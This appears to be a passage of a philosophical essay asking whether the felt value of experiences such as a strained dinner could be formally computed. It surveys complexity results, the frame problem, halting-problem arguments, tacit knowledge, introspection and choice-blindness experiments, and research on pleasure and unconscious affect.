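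Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi made the process interactive by adding the other agent's mind to the state. You now assign probabilities to what is happening in the restaurant and to different models of your friend. Each model includes your friend's aims and the probabilities your friend assigns, including probabilities for models of you. To stop this nesting from going on forever, they set a highest level. A level-0 agent treats other people as part of the environment, a level-1 agent thinks about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent can think about level-1 agents, and so on.

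Suppose your friend goes quiet. To interpret this, you have to ask what your friend would do if annoyed with you and what they would do if merely tired. In this framework, you predict a person's action by solving their decision problem, which may contain a model of your decision problem. If you consider *M* possible models at each level and stop after *l* levels, you have to solve about *M*ˡ ordinary problems, or about a thousand with ten models and three levels.

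The ordinary problems are already hard. Stenseke explains that finding the best plan is PSPACE-complete if the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists widely believe that they are intractable. If there is no limit on the number of steps, no procedure can find the best plan in every case.

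These results weaken the reply that feeling is only rating, because rating the evening involves understanding your friend, which involves searching through what your friend might do. But the theorems are about finding the best plan in any possible world. You probably assume that an annoyed friend will do one of a few things, without working out which would serve your friend best. People may also reason very few levels deep.

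### Why the theorems about ethics disagree

Reynolds (2005), in *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations*, compared how hard it is to evaluate an action under hedonism, which judges it by pleasure and pain; consequentialism, which judges it by outcomes in general; and deontology, which judges it by whether the act itself is right. He defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each position and analysed how long it takes to meet it. He found that hedonism was the least complex and the other two were equally complex. According to Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Reynolds found that consequentialism and deontology need exponential time in the worst case.

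Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel later studied how to judge a whole plan, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019). Stenseke reports that, in the journal version of this work, the time needed for the deontological test grows in proportion to the size of the problem, while the utilitarian test is PSPACE-complete.

The definitions explain the gap. Lindner and colleagues give every action a number in advance, negative if the action is bad in itself. A plan passes the deontological test if it contains no action with a negative number, so a plan with ten actions needs ten checks. A plan passes the utilitarian test if it leads to a situation at least as good as any other the agent could have reached. If 30 on-off features describe each situation, there may be a billion situations to compare.

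The tests have been applied to the well-known case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it to a track where it will kill one. Each person counts as +1 if alive and −1 if dead, so diverting the trolley gives 5 − 1 = 4 and doing nothing gives 1 − 5 = −4. The comparison is trivial because only two outcomes are possible. A third test forbids causing harm. A plan passes it if every harm at the end would still have happened whichever combination of the agent's actions was left out. Checking a plan with ten actions can therefore mean considering up to 1,024 versions of it.

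In this framework, the value of an outcome is a plain sum over the facts that hold in it, so even a utilitarian can rate one outcome quickly. Comparing that outcome with everything else that could have happened takes much more computation.

Reynolds can be right about deontology, and so can Lindner and colleagues, because the difficulty depends on what information the agent already has. An agent with a number for every action only has to look it up. An agent that must work out whether an action counts as harming someone has to trace its consequences, which requires most of the computation the first agent avoids. Stenseke describes the extreme case, in which an agent has stored the correct action for every possible situation. Acting well would then take a single step, but someone would first have to gather all that knowledge, and storing it would take an enormous amount of memory.

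Stenseke and Balkenius demonstrate this trade-off in a small simulation. Their agents repeatedly met ten situations, each with several possible actions whose initially unknown values lay between −40 and +40. One agent tried every action, and from then on compared all the values each time it acted. Another also tried every action, but then stored the best one for each situation as a rule. It reached the same values with a twentieth of the resources.

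Quick feelings may be like those rules, left over from evaluations that were once slow. But the agents made 300 decisions in the same ten situations, while no two dinners are quite the same. The mind can reuse a stored evaluation only if it can treat a new dinner as similar to an old one, and learning which differences to ignore also takes computation.

### Deciding what is relevant

All of these counts start from a finished list, but a mind first has to decide what belongs on it. It must identify what is relevant without checking everything that isn't, which philosophers call the frame problem.

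On the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, Peter Hankins retells Daniel Dennett's story of three robots. The first robot needs its spare battery, so it pulls out the trolley the battery is on, but fails to notice that the trolley is also carrying a bomb. The engineers design a second robot to consider the consequences of its actions, and it gets stuck deducing everything that might follow from moving a trolley. They design a third to consider only the relevant consequences, but it also gets stuck, because it checks every consequence to decide whether it is relevant.

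The list account faces the same difficulty at the restaurant. The song on the loudspeakers is irrelevant to the evening unless your friend danced to it at a wedding that ended in divorce. Hankins accepts that the number of combinations explodes but thinks the difficulty arises earlier, because the range of things to consider is already "indefinably large" before anyone combines them. He calls such problems inexhaustible. If he is right, restricting the calculation to pairs does not help, because the list of single facts is already endless.

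Hankins believes people avoid this problem through recognition, which he thinks cannot consist of following rules. You have to recognise the things a rule applies to before you can apply it. If you recognised them by a further rule, you would first have to recognise some smaller things, and so on without end.

That regress stops if the lowest level needs no recognition. A light-sensitive cell in the eye responds to light without identifying anything, and image-recognition programs start from the brightness of pixels and calculate from it that an image shows a mug. One reader of the post objected that failing to see how to write a rule is not evidence that no rule exists. Another suggested that brains mostly ignore the frame problem, responding to what evolution and past rewards have tuned them to and registering the rest when something goes wrong. Hankins replied that no built-in tuning could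 be enough, because anything can turn out to be relevant to anything.

People don't always notice what is relevant, which makes his reply easier to answer. You may see your friend's face fall and never connect it with the song. Another reader tells a joke about a mechanic who has already opened the passenger door of a locked car and is now working on the driver's door. Hankins grants that people make such mistakes but points out that they don't freeze as the robots do.

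If the feeling depends only on what catches your attention, it has a finite number of inputs. The mind also doesn't need to inspect the irrelevant items one at a time. In the Conscious Turing Machine, for example, each processor bids for attention on behalf of its own information, and most bids lose. This avoids the third robot's mistake, though it doesn't explain how a processor sets its bid.

An outsider who wants to write the list in advance still has a serious problem. The song matters to your friend and to hardly anyone else in the room, but a general list of the facts relevant to an evening would have to include the song and everything else that could upset somebody.

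### The halting problem

A bolder objection is that some judgements are impossible to compute, even with unlimited time. It is usually based on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever.

Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, uses Turing's theorem to argue that machines that infer their moral principles from examples cannot act morally. He imagines a military drone sent to destroy enemy aircraft. It has inferred that it should destroy military targets, minimise harm to bystanders and respect international law. Just before the strike, civilians gather near the target, and the drone has to reconsider. Passamonti then imagines a separate "Moral Checking Machine" meant to determine whether the drone will reach a new decision. By Turing's theorem, no such machine can be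 reliable in every case. The drone might therefore go ahead with the strike because it was still calculating and had not reached a new decision.

The theorem does not support so strong a conclusion. It rules out a single checker that works for all programs, but it is often easy to prove that a particular program will stop. An engineer could make sure the drone always stops by having it abort the mission if it has no answer after five seconds. Passamonti might object that running out of time is not a moral decision. But he also claims that a human operator would always decide, even though people can be indecisive too, and he gives no argument that they are free of the same problem. He concedes that some of the drone's decisions would be computable, and claims only that nobody could be sure beforehand which ones it would reach. Being unable to predict whether the drone will decide does not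 show that it can't.

Hankins draws on a similar result about tiles. No program can determine, for every set of tile shapes, whether copies of them could cover an infinite floor. Yet mathematicians have proved that some sets can, even though the pattern never repeats. The comparison is between what a program can do for all sets and what people have done for a few. A computer can also check those proofs, and nobody has shown that people could settle every case.

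The halting problem is even less of an obstacle to computing felt value, because the finite table of reports described earlier could in principle hold all the answers. Aaronson makes a similar point about conversation. Two people will only ever exchange a finite amount of information, at most 10²⁰ bits by his generous estimate, so a table could list every possible history of their conversation and what one of them would say after each one. The table would be finite, though too large to fit in the observable universe. Someone who thinks a computer could never imitate a person therefore has to argue that it would need too much time or memory.

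### What people do must be feasible for them

The critic can still claim that the calculation is too large. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (van Rooij, 2008) argues that human minds have limited resources, so whatever they compute must be tractable for them. If a psychologist proposes that people calculate a function that is intractable for the situations they deal with, then the psychologist has proposed the wrong function. For example, a theory that people pick the best of a billion salads is false. But people do quickly feel good or bad at dinner, so if that feeling results from a calculation, the calculation must be feasible.

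Aaronson sees no reason to believe that brains can solve problems that are intractable for computers, an assumption that would avoid this conclusion. Most people can check that 43 × 37 is 1,591, but far fewer could find those factors from the product alone. If people could solve intractable problems in general, they should be able to factor enormous numbers, but they are worse at this than computers.

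People are sometimes much better than computer programs at finding structure in a problem. You can see at once that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes if each hole takes only one. Aaronson describes standard puzzle-solving programs that instead try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. But the person avoids the large calculation, and Aaronson points out that nobody has shown that a better program couldn't do the same.

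Van Rooij also argues that the usual definition of "tractable" is too strict for psychology. A calculation can be exponential in one quantity and still be feasible if that quantity stays small. Suppose a task takes 2ᵏ × *n* steps, where *n* is the number of facts in view and *k* is the number that interact in complicated ways. With a thousand facts, of which five interact, the task takes 32,000 steps. If it took 2ⁿ steps instead, the number of steps would have 302 digits. Similarly, the chains of thoughts about thoughts become too large to compute only if people follow them deeply.

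Psychologists can use her thesis to decide which theories to reject, but not to find out which function people compute or whether anyone could write it down. A defender of the list account also has to show that his own formula is tractable, rather than assume it must be because people have feelings.

Many people would reply that the brain only approximates the calculation. This works if the goal is a salad better than 99 per cent of the others, even in the worst version of the salad bar problem, where all structure has been removed. In five minutes, a person could imagine 300 salads chosen at random, and the chance that at least one is among the best one per cent is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. But random sampling can't guarantee a salad that tastes nearly as good as the very best, because the best may be far better than the second best.

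*Bayesian Intractability Is Not an Ailment That Approximation Can Cure* (Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij, 2011) warns that, in general, approximating can itself be intractable. The paper examines the view that people use the rules of probability to work out the causes of what they see. The standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. For example, your friend's silence might have arrows coming from the food, a bad day at work and something you said.

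Calculating exact probabilities in such networks is intractable in general, assuming, as nearly all computer scientists do, that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find. Stenseke lists proofs that approximating those probabilities is also intractable in general. He also describes a kindergarten with more children than babysitters, where the children get up to new mischief whenever they are unwatched. In the general version of this problem, finding even an approximately best schedule for the babysitters' attention is intractable.

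The claim that the brain approximates is an explanation only if it identifies a feature of the situation that makes approximation, or exact calculation, feasible. One such feature is a chain of causes, in which each cause has one effect, which causes the next. The number of steps then grows only in proportion to the length of the chain, so thirty yes-or-no links take about 120 steps, even though they have about a billion possible combinations. Finding the most probable explanation of what you see is also feasible when the network is not too interconnected, or when one explanation is much more likely than the rest.

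A friend who takes one mouthful at a new restaurant, looks at the plate and pushes it away is an easy case. If people's sense of a situation rests on calculations of this kind, they should be slower or less accurate when a friend goes quiet for one of several entangled reasons, none of which stands out.

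## The view that the judgement cannot be written down

Even if the calculation behind a feeling is small enough for a brain to carry out, somebody would have to know what it is before they could write it down. Critics who appeal to tacit judgement think nobody will ever know it, however patiently a programmer questions you about how you can tell that your friend is annoyed and not just tired.

Many who hold this view start from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), Polanyi writes that "we can know more than we can tell." For example, you can pick out a familiar face among a million others, but you usually can't say how.

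### Attending from one thing to another

In *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, published the same year, Polanyi describes someone feeling their way in the dark with a stick. At first they notice the stick jerking against their palm, but with practice they feel the tip touching a wall or a chair leg instead. They now attend *from* the jerks *to* the object. Polanyi calls their awareness of the jerks subsidiary and their awareness of the object focal. Tacit knowing is the act of joining the subsidiary clues into the object they focus on.

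Polanyi thinks we read faces in the same way, and that the mood of a face is the joint meaning of its features. When your friend speaks flatly and eats slowly at dinner, you attend from these clues to their disappointment. You could pick out some clues if you tried, but you can never experience others by themselves, such as the contractions of your own eye muscles that help you see how far away something is.

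Trying to pick out the clues can also ruin the judgement. A word loses its meaning if you repeat it and listen closely to its sound, and a pianist who concentrates on his fingers can become unable to play. This makes it harder to compile the list by asking people to examine their feelings. But the difficulty affects only the person doing the judging, so someone else can film the pianist's fingers without disturbing his playing.

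Polanyi also cites an experiment by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. People soon showed signs of expecting a shock when one of those syllables appeared, but they couldn't identify the syllables responsible. This is close to what we have been calling subconscious affect. Although the participants couldn't state the rule, it was a short list of syllables that the experimenters had written.

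Polanyi gives a formula for one of his own examples of tacit skill. A cyclist moving at speed *v* and tipping over at an angle *a* must steer into a curve with a radius proportional to *v*²/*a* to stay upright. At 5 metres a second, the radius is about 29 metres for a lean of 5 degrees and about 14 metres for a lean of 10 degrees. Nobody learns to cycle from this, and Polanyi concludes that such knowledge is useless unless the rider also has it tacitly. He is right that the rider needs tacit knowledge, but the formula is still a written rule for something that cyclists do and can't explain.

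### Rules that need further rules

An older argument, from Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), is meant to show that rules alone cannot explain intelligent action. Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then obeying it. A person can consult a rule well or stupidly. If consulting it well requires a second rule, then consulting the second rule well requires a third, and so on, so the person never acts.

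To follow the rule "apologise if your choice has spoiled someone's evening", you have to judge whether the evening is spoiled and whether this is the moment to apologise. You would also need judgement to apply a further rule defining "spoiled", as in Hankins's point about recognition.

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil does this correctly up to 1,000 and then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, believing he is going on in the same way. The teacher can explain further, but the pupil can misunderstand the explanation too. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people show it in what they do.

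Both arguments are good against the theory that people consult rules before everything they do, but much weaker against the claim that a computer could reproduce the result. A computer doesn't consult its lowest-level instructions. They cause changes in its circuits, so the regress stops there for the same reason that it stops at a light-sensitive cell in the eye. People still decide whether the result is correct. A calculator that gives 1,004 after 1,000 is faulty because people add differently. Similarly, a program that detects spoiled evenings is right or wrong according to what people count as spoiled, and its programmer has to learn that from them.

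Hubert Dreyfus made arguments of this kind against artificial intelligence research in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972, revised 1979 and 1992). The programs he criticised used facts and rules that researchers had typed in. Dreyfus thought beginners rely on rules, while experts mostly respond to the situation as a whole. An experienced driver, for instance, slows down before a bend without applying a rule about speeds and angles.

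He also argued that adding more facts cannot capture context, because what a fact means depends on the context. If your friend leaves half the dish, the food may be bad, the portion may be huge or your friend may be unwell. You can add "the portion is huge" to your list of facts, but that matters less if your friend normally finishes everything. This is related to the frame problem, but the difficulty here is knowing what the facts mean once you have found them.

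A defender of the list account can reply that Dreyfus has described interactions between facts, and that the list can include them. It can assign one number to the combination of "left half the dish" and "the portion is huge", as it does for the pineapple and the tomatoes. Dreyfus's objection succeeds only if each new fact changes the meaning of many others, and he gives reasons to expect this.

Dreyfus accepted that scientists may be able to describe a thing's behaviour with equations that the thing doesn't follow as rules. Planets, for example, move according to differential equations without solving them. He could therefore allow that the physics of the brain is computable. He mainly objected to the idea that the mind works on separate facts that we can name.

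### Unspoken, bodily and social knowledge

In a passage that Kiesling quotes in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins writes that Polanyi made tacit knowledge seem more mysterious than it is. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins (2010) separates three things that Polanyi had called tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if someone made the effort. For example, you may know that your friend dislikes new restaurants because of a bad birthday dinner years ago, but never have mentioned it. A patient interviewer could learn this from you and add it to the list. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, Collins calls this idea the key to distinguishing the three kinds of tacit knowledge.

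Somatic tacit knowledge is knowledge that our bodies use but we can't describe, such as how to balance on a bicycle. At the restaurant, it might include hearing the strain in your friend's voice when they say the fish is fine. You can't explain how you hear it, but a researcher could record the voice and look for changes in pitch and timing. In *Bicycling on the Moon* (2007), Collins argues that we can't cycle by following a formula because we are too slow. If a bicycle fell over slowly enough, a rider could work out each correction and then make it.

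Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and individuals draw on it. Collins's examples include the rules of language. He compares the people in a society to the neurones in a brain. According to Taber (2013), in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, Collins regards individuals as parasites on what the society knows. Riding a bicycle in traffic also involves some of this knowledge, because the rider has to know what other road users will expect.

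Much of what makes a dinner pleasant or unpleasant depends on a group's customs. Suppose your friend puts a phone on the table, face up. In one circle of friends this is an insult, in another nobody notices, and in a third it is fine if the phone's owner has a child at home with a babysitter. You could film both diners, measure their pulses and interview them about their past, and still not know how rude it was, because that depends on what many people outside the restaurant do and tolerate.

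That makes the social kind the hardest to capture in a fixed list. An interviewer only has to add the bad birthday once, and the sound of a strained voice probably changes little from year to year. But a phone on the table can go from shocking to normal within a decade without anyone announcing a new rule, so even an excellent list would get worse every year if nobody revised it.

### How well people know their own reasons

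This view assumes that people can't say what their judgements are based on, and psychologists have tested that assumption. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. No one gave position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

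Another of their experiments was about feeling. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib, a description of the baby, or both. Leaving out either passage changed the average rating of emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read about the crib said the description had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read the passages predicted almost the same effects as the others reported. Nisbett and Wilson explain this by proposing that both groups were consulting a shared theory about what ought to move a reader.

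Some people even got the direction of a cause wrong. Students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Most of those who saw the cold version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent irritating. They said these had made them dislike him. He looked and sounded the same in the warm version, but most students who saw it found all three attractive.

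Nisbett and Wilson admit that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports, which is a reason to doubt that an expert could write the list by reflection alone.

Philosophers and psychologists have since disputed the broader conclusion. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking experiment is the wrong test because introspection is supposed to reveal the decision process itself, and the position of the stockings is a cause of that process. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help someone compiling a list, who needs the causes.

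*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) is a more serious challenge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic, and reported how much each feature had counted. Morris and colleagues compared these reports with the weights that best explained the choices. For the average participant, the correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in a second and 0.57 in a third that used films. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relation.) On average, 147 decision scientists guessed a correlation of 0.44 for homes.

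People also knew their own weights better than outsiders did. Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and earned money for accuracy, had correlations 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films. So people weren't just repeating common wisdom about what matters in a home.

These results show that the premise is too strong as a general claim. But Morris and colleagues described each home in a table of nine named features, so the participants only had to say how much each one had mattered. In the stocking experiment, people had to come up with the cause themselves, and people at a dinner aren't given a list of features either. Morris and colleagues suspect that people have less access to influences that aren't as explicit, and that social choices may be harder to report on.

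In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly swapped the cards after the choice, handed people the face they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent when their later remarks were included.

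Their explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for faces they really had chosen. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which couldn't have been the reasons for their choice. Others fitted only the face they had originally chosen, such as praise for a smile when the woman in the photograph they were given looked solemn. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

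How often people notice the manipulation depends a good deal on the design. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* reports a detection rate of 16.9 per cent for a computerised version in Singapore. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, where the experimenters altered people's ratings, the rate was 40.5 per cent.

Participants may also notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran two computerised experiments with 64 people, measured their pupils, and later asked them to pick out the swapped pairs. Participants' pupils widened after swaps, including swaps they hadn't mentioned. Grassi and colleagues estimate that people had noticed 65.5 per cent of the unmentioned swaps. Many of those who kept quiet thought they had pressed the wrong key or that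 the swaps were part of the experiment.

That estimate combines two very different results. With colour photographs of varied subjects, people later identified 115 of the 138 swaps they had not mentioned at the time. With faces, which Johansson and colleagues had used, they identified only 20 of 68, and more than a third of all the pairs they picked out had never been swapped. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. The effect is probably real for unfamiliar faces and much weaker for things that are easier to tell apart.

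People can give reasons for a choice they never made even when they notice the swap. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never mentioned a swap, eight admitted to doing this. A fluent explanation of why an evening felt bad is therefore weak evidence of what made it feel bad.

### From "cannot be stated" to "cannot be computed"

There may still be a rule, as there is for the order of adjectives. Nisbett and Wilson could prove the shoppers wrong only because they had found that people favour the stockings on the right. The shoppers had missed this pattern, but it is easy to write down.

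Vision is the best test of whether judgements that people cannot put into words are therefore impossible to compute. Polanyi uses perception as his model of tacit knowing, and Nisbett and Wilson remark that it would be absurd to ask people how much they relied on converging lines to judge depth. If a judgement could be computed only when people could state how they made it, nobody should be able to compute what we see.

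One of Polanyi's own examples is a pair of stereoscopic photographs, which no explicit instruction can make you see as a single solid scene. But the distances in the scene follow from a short formula. Place two cameras side by side, facing the same way, a distance *B* apart. If a point's position shifts by *d* between the two pictures, its distance from the cameras is

*Z* = *fB*/*d*,

where *f* is the focal length, in the same units as the shift. With *f* at 1,000 pixels and the cameras 6.5 centimetres apart, about the spacing of human eyes, a shift of 65 pixels means that the point is 1 metre away. A shift of 13 pixels means 5 metres.

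Matching the points in one picture to those in the other is harder. In 1976, David Marr and Tomaso Poggio published a procedure that does this for patterns of random dots. It assumes that each point has at most one match and that depth mostly changes smoothly. They got these assumptions by thinking about physical surfaces, and could not have got them by asking people how they see.

So a person can be unable to explain how they make a judgement even though it follows a procedure that someone else can state. *Tacit knowledge and its antonyms* (2012) accuses Collins of blurring the difference between a process and our knowledge of it. It is the same mistake to infer that a judgement can't be computed because the person making it can't explain it.

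Polanyi could answer that people still need tacit knowledge to understand the formula. A learner who has memorised the driving manual still has to work out which pedal it refers to. But astronomers also need tacit knowledge to understand the formulas for eclipses, and they can still predict eclipses. If all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, this dependence is no special reason to think felt value is uncomputable.

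The comparison with sight is imperfect because we can check a calculated distance with a tape measure, but we can check a calculated feeling only against people's reports, behaviour and bodily reactions. That makes it harder to know whether a model of feeling is right, but it doesn't show that such a model is impossible.

The argument from tacit judgement therefore fails as a claim about all formal models. We can't explain how we see or how we feel, so a critic who wants to defend that claim needs some other feature that is true of feeling but not of seeing.

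The argument is much stronger against lists that people write by hand. A programmer who interviewed diners would collect many entries like the messy crib, which sound right but have no effect, and would miss entries like the position of the stockings. Experiments can correct the list, but slowly. Dreyfus recognised in his 1992 edition that models that learn from examples avoid this difficulty, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do unless they had similar bodies and needs.

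Changing social practice is a problem for any fixed model, whether written by hand or trained. Including the date and the community among the inputs would account for past changes, and new observations could keep the model up to date. It would still have trouble with customs that people haven't settled yet, such as whether you may wear camera glasses to dinner, but people aren't sure how to feel about these cases either.

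## Whether there is one quantity to compute

In the examples so far, a program that works out how a dinner feels has returned a single number, such as +3 or −4. The list account depends on that number existing, and so do its critics' objections. A calculation can be too large, or a rule impossible to state, only if there is a definite answer to calculate.

People trade pleasures against pains so routinely that it seems easy to believe a single quantity measures both. They will put up with a cold table for good food, unless the table is too cold.

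### Pleasure as a common currency

The physiologist Michel Cabanac built a theory on trades like this. An animal that is hungry, cold and tired can't act on every need at once, so its brain must rank them, which requires a common measure. Cabanac thinks that measure is pleasure. In his earlier experiments, people had to weigh hunger, fatigue, cold or pain against things like money or a video game. They chose whatever gave the largest sum of the two pleasures.

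Cabanac, Guillaume and colleagues (2002), in *Pleasure in decision-making situations*, asked whether the same holds for decisions that don't involve the body. In three experiments with 12 people each, participants read descriptions of situations and decisions one at a time and rated how pleasant or unpleasant each was to read, using a numerical scale they chose themselves.

The first experiment used 23 dilemmas from other researchers' studies, such as whether to vaccinate a child when the vaccine sometimes kills. For 16 of them, the earlier researchers had recorded what people chose. The more often people in the earlier studies had chosen an option, the more of the new participants took pleasure in reading it (rank correlation 0.85).

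In the second experiment, people rated how pleasant they found four responses to each of 50 everyday situations. Someone who finds a wallet, for example, could leave it, hand it in, hand it in without the cash or keep it. They then said what they would do. They chose the response they had rated least pleasant less than 2 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. In 20 of the situations they also marked the most ethical response, and they had chosen an unethical one in about four of them. Of those unethical choices, 64 per cent were the response they had rated most pleasant, which counts against the explanation that people simply enjoyed reading about good behaviour and then chose it.

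The third experiment replaced the situations with short mathematical problems, each with four proposed answers. On average, participants picked as correct the answer they had most enjoyed reading on 60 per cent of the problems, compared with 34 per cent expected by chance. (Chance is above 25 per cent because people gave some answers equal ratings.) For wrong answers alone, the figures were 50 and 35 per cent.

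Cabanac and colleagues acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove that pleasure drives the choice. They regard the wrong answers as a better test because knowledge of mathematics can't explain them. But mistaken beliefs can explain them, since someone who thinks that 7 × 8 is 54 will be satisfied to read it and later pick it. The participants also had to give one number per item, so the experiments could not have revealed a second scale if there was one.

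The argument from ranking also has a gap. If you rank a set of options consistently, you can always assign them numbers, with higher numbers for better options. But any other numbers in the same order would work equally well, so adding them up is meaningless, and nothing about them shows that they measure pleasure.

In a follow-up on political and social problems, Cabanac and Bonniot-Cabanac (2007), in *Decision making*, found that people chose different options when the questionnaire grouped the items by theme than when it shuffled them. Pleasure ratings predicted the choices equally well in both cases. If pleasure is the common scale on which people compare options, an option's value on that scale depends on the other options presented, and a model would need those among its inputs.

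### Reactions that people don't report

If the quantity exists, it might be present without the person feeling it. The soft-drink experiments are the best-known evidence for this, and the full report by Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger (2005), in *Unconscious Affective Reactions to Masked Happy Versus Angry Faces Influence Consumption Behavior*, shows how large the effect was. In the first experiment, 39 students saw eight hidden faces for 16 milliseconds each. These are the estimates for a student who was considerably thirstier than average:

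| Hidden faces | Poured | Drank | Mood (−5 to +5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

Mood shifted slightly in the direction opposite to the expected one, but the change could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, 29 students each took a single sip of the drink. Those who were thirsty were willing to pay 38 cents for a can after being shown happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones.

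The effect is large but fragile. The effect on price disappeared when people filled in a mood questionnaire before valuing the drink, so the figures of 38 and 10 cents come from only part of an already small group. In both experiments, a second round with faces of the opposite kind had no effect.

The same laboratory later repeated part of the work with 50 students. In *Influence of Suboptimally and Optimally Presented Affective Pictures and Words*, Winkielman and Gogolushko (2018) showed faces for either 10 milliseconds (hidden) or 200 milliseconds (visible). People again drank more after happy faces than after angry ones (34 grams against 27 when the faces were hidden), and their mood again stayed the same. The difference in how much they poured was small enough to be chance. Visible faces had about the same effect as hidden ones, so hiding the faces doesn't seem essential. Winkielman and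 Gogolushko call their conclusion about unchanged feelings very tentative, since showing no difference would take far more people.

A different objection is that people may have consciously seen the faces. In the 2005 test of visibility, participants had to say which of two faces had just flashed up, and they did no better than guessing. But Shevrin, Panksepp and colleagues (2012), in *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, point out that both faces in each pair had the same expression. So the test showed that people couldn't tell who they had seen, but not whether they could tell a smile from a scowl. In an older study that varied the expression, people performed well above chance.

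Shevrin and colleagues then ran experiments in which they flashed pleasant and unpleasant words too briefly for people to detect. The words didn't change people's ratings of how pleasant they felt. They did change ratings of how powerful people felt, but only after a switch from one kind of word to the other, and a second experiment found the same effect. Shevrin and Panksepp, the paper's first two authors, disagree about whether affect can be unconscious, and the result is compatible with both views. If it can, as Shevrin thinks, an unfelt good or bad reaction could have changed how powerful people felt. If it can't, as Panksepp thinks, the meaning of the words could have changed people's mood without any unfelt affect in between.

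The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett thinks the label is a mistake. In *Affective realism*, a note to her book *How Emotions Are Made*, she writes that people in the drink experiments are aware of their affect but not of its source. This fits the cases in which mood does change, but she would also need to explain why people in the drink experiments didn't report the affect they felt.

### Whether a pain can go unfelt

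The same dispute about pain is older. Philosophers have usually treated an unfelt pain as a contradiction, and have often claimed that common sense agrees. But if you have a headache and get so absorbed in a friend's story that you don't notice it for ten minutes, did the headache stop, or did you just stop feeling it?

Reuter and Sytsma (2020), in *Unfelt Pain*, asked people with no training in philosophy about cases of this kind, and they tended to think that unfelt pains are possible and even quite common. Salomons and colleagues (2022), in *Is Pain "All in Your Mind"?*, found that people's answers depend on the story they read. People treat pain as something in the mind when a story emphasises its mental side, and their answers shift again when they read both sorts of story together.

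These surveys are good evidence against the claim that ordinary speakers reject unfelt pain, but they can't show whether anything bad was happening to you during those ten minutes. A model that adds up moments still has to assign those minutes a value. If the headache continued at −3 per minute, they contribute −30 to the evening's total, but if a pain has to be felt, they contribute nothing.

### Wanting without liking

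In the second drink experiment, thirsty students wanted more of the drink and would pay more for it after being shown hidden happy faces, but they did not rate it as more delicious. This result matters more for the single scale than the dispute about awareness does. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the neuroscientist Kent Berridge explains it as a change in how strongly the drink attracted the students. On this reading, the faces changed how much they wanted the drink, and may not have changed their pleasure.

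Berridge's distinction comes from work on rats. A rat that tastes sugar licks its lips, and one that tastes something bitter gapes, much as human babies do. When Berridge and Terry Robinson destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved with food beside them. Yet they licked their lips as usual when the researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Mice bred to have extra dopamine ran to a sweet reward more eagerly than normal mice but showed no more signs of enjoying it.

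Berridge and Kringelbach (2008), in *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure*, conclude that reward has several parts with separate brain mechanisms, although it looks like one process. The main parts are liking (the pleasure itself), wanting (the motivation to get something) and learning. They normally rise and fall together, but in addiction people crave a drug that they say they hardly enjoy any more.

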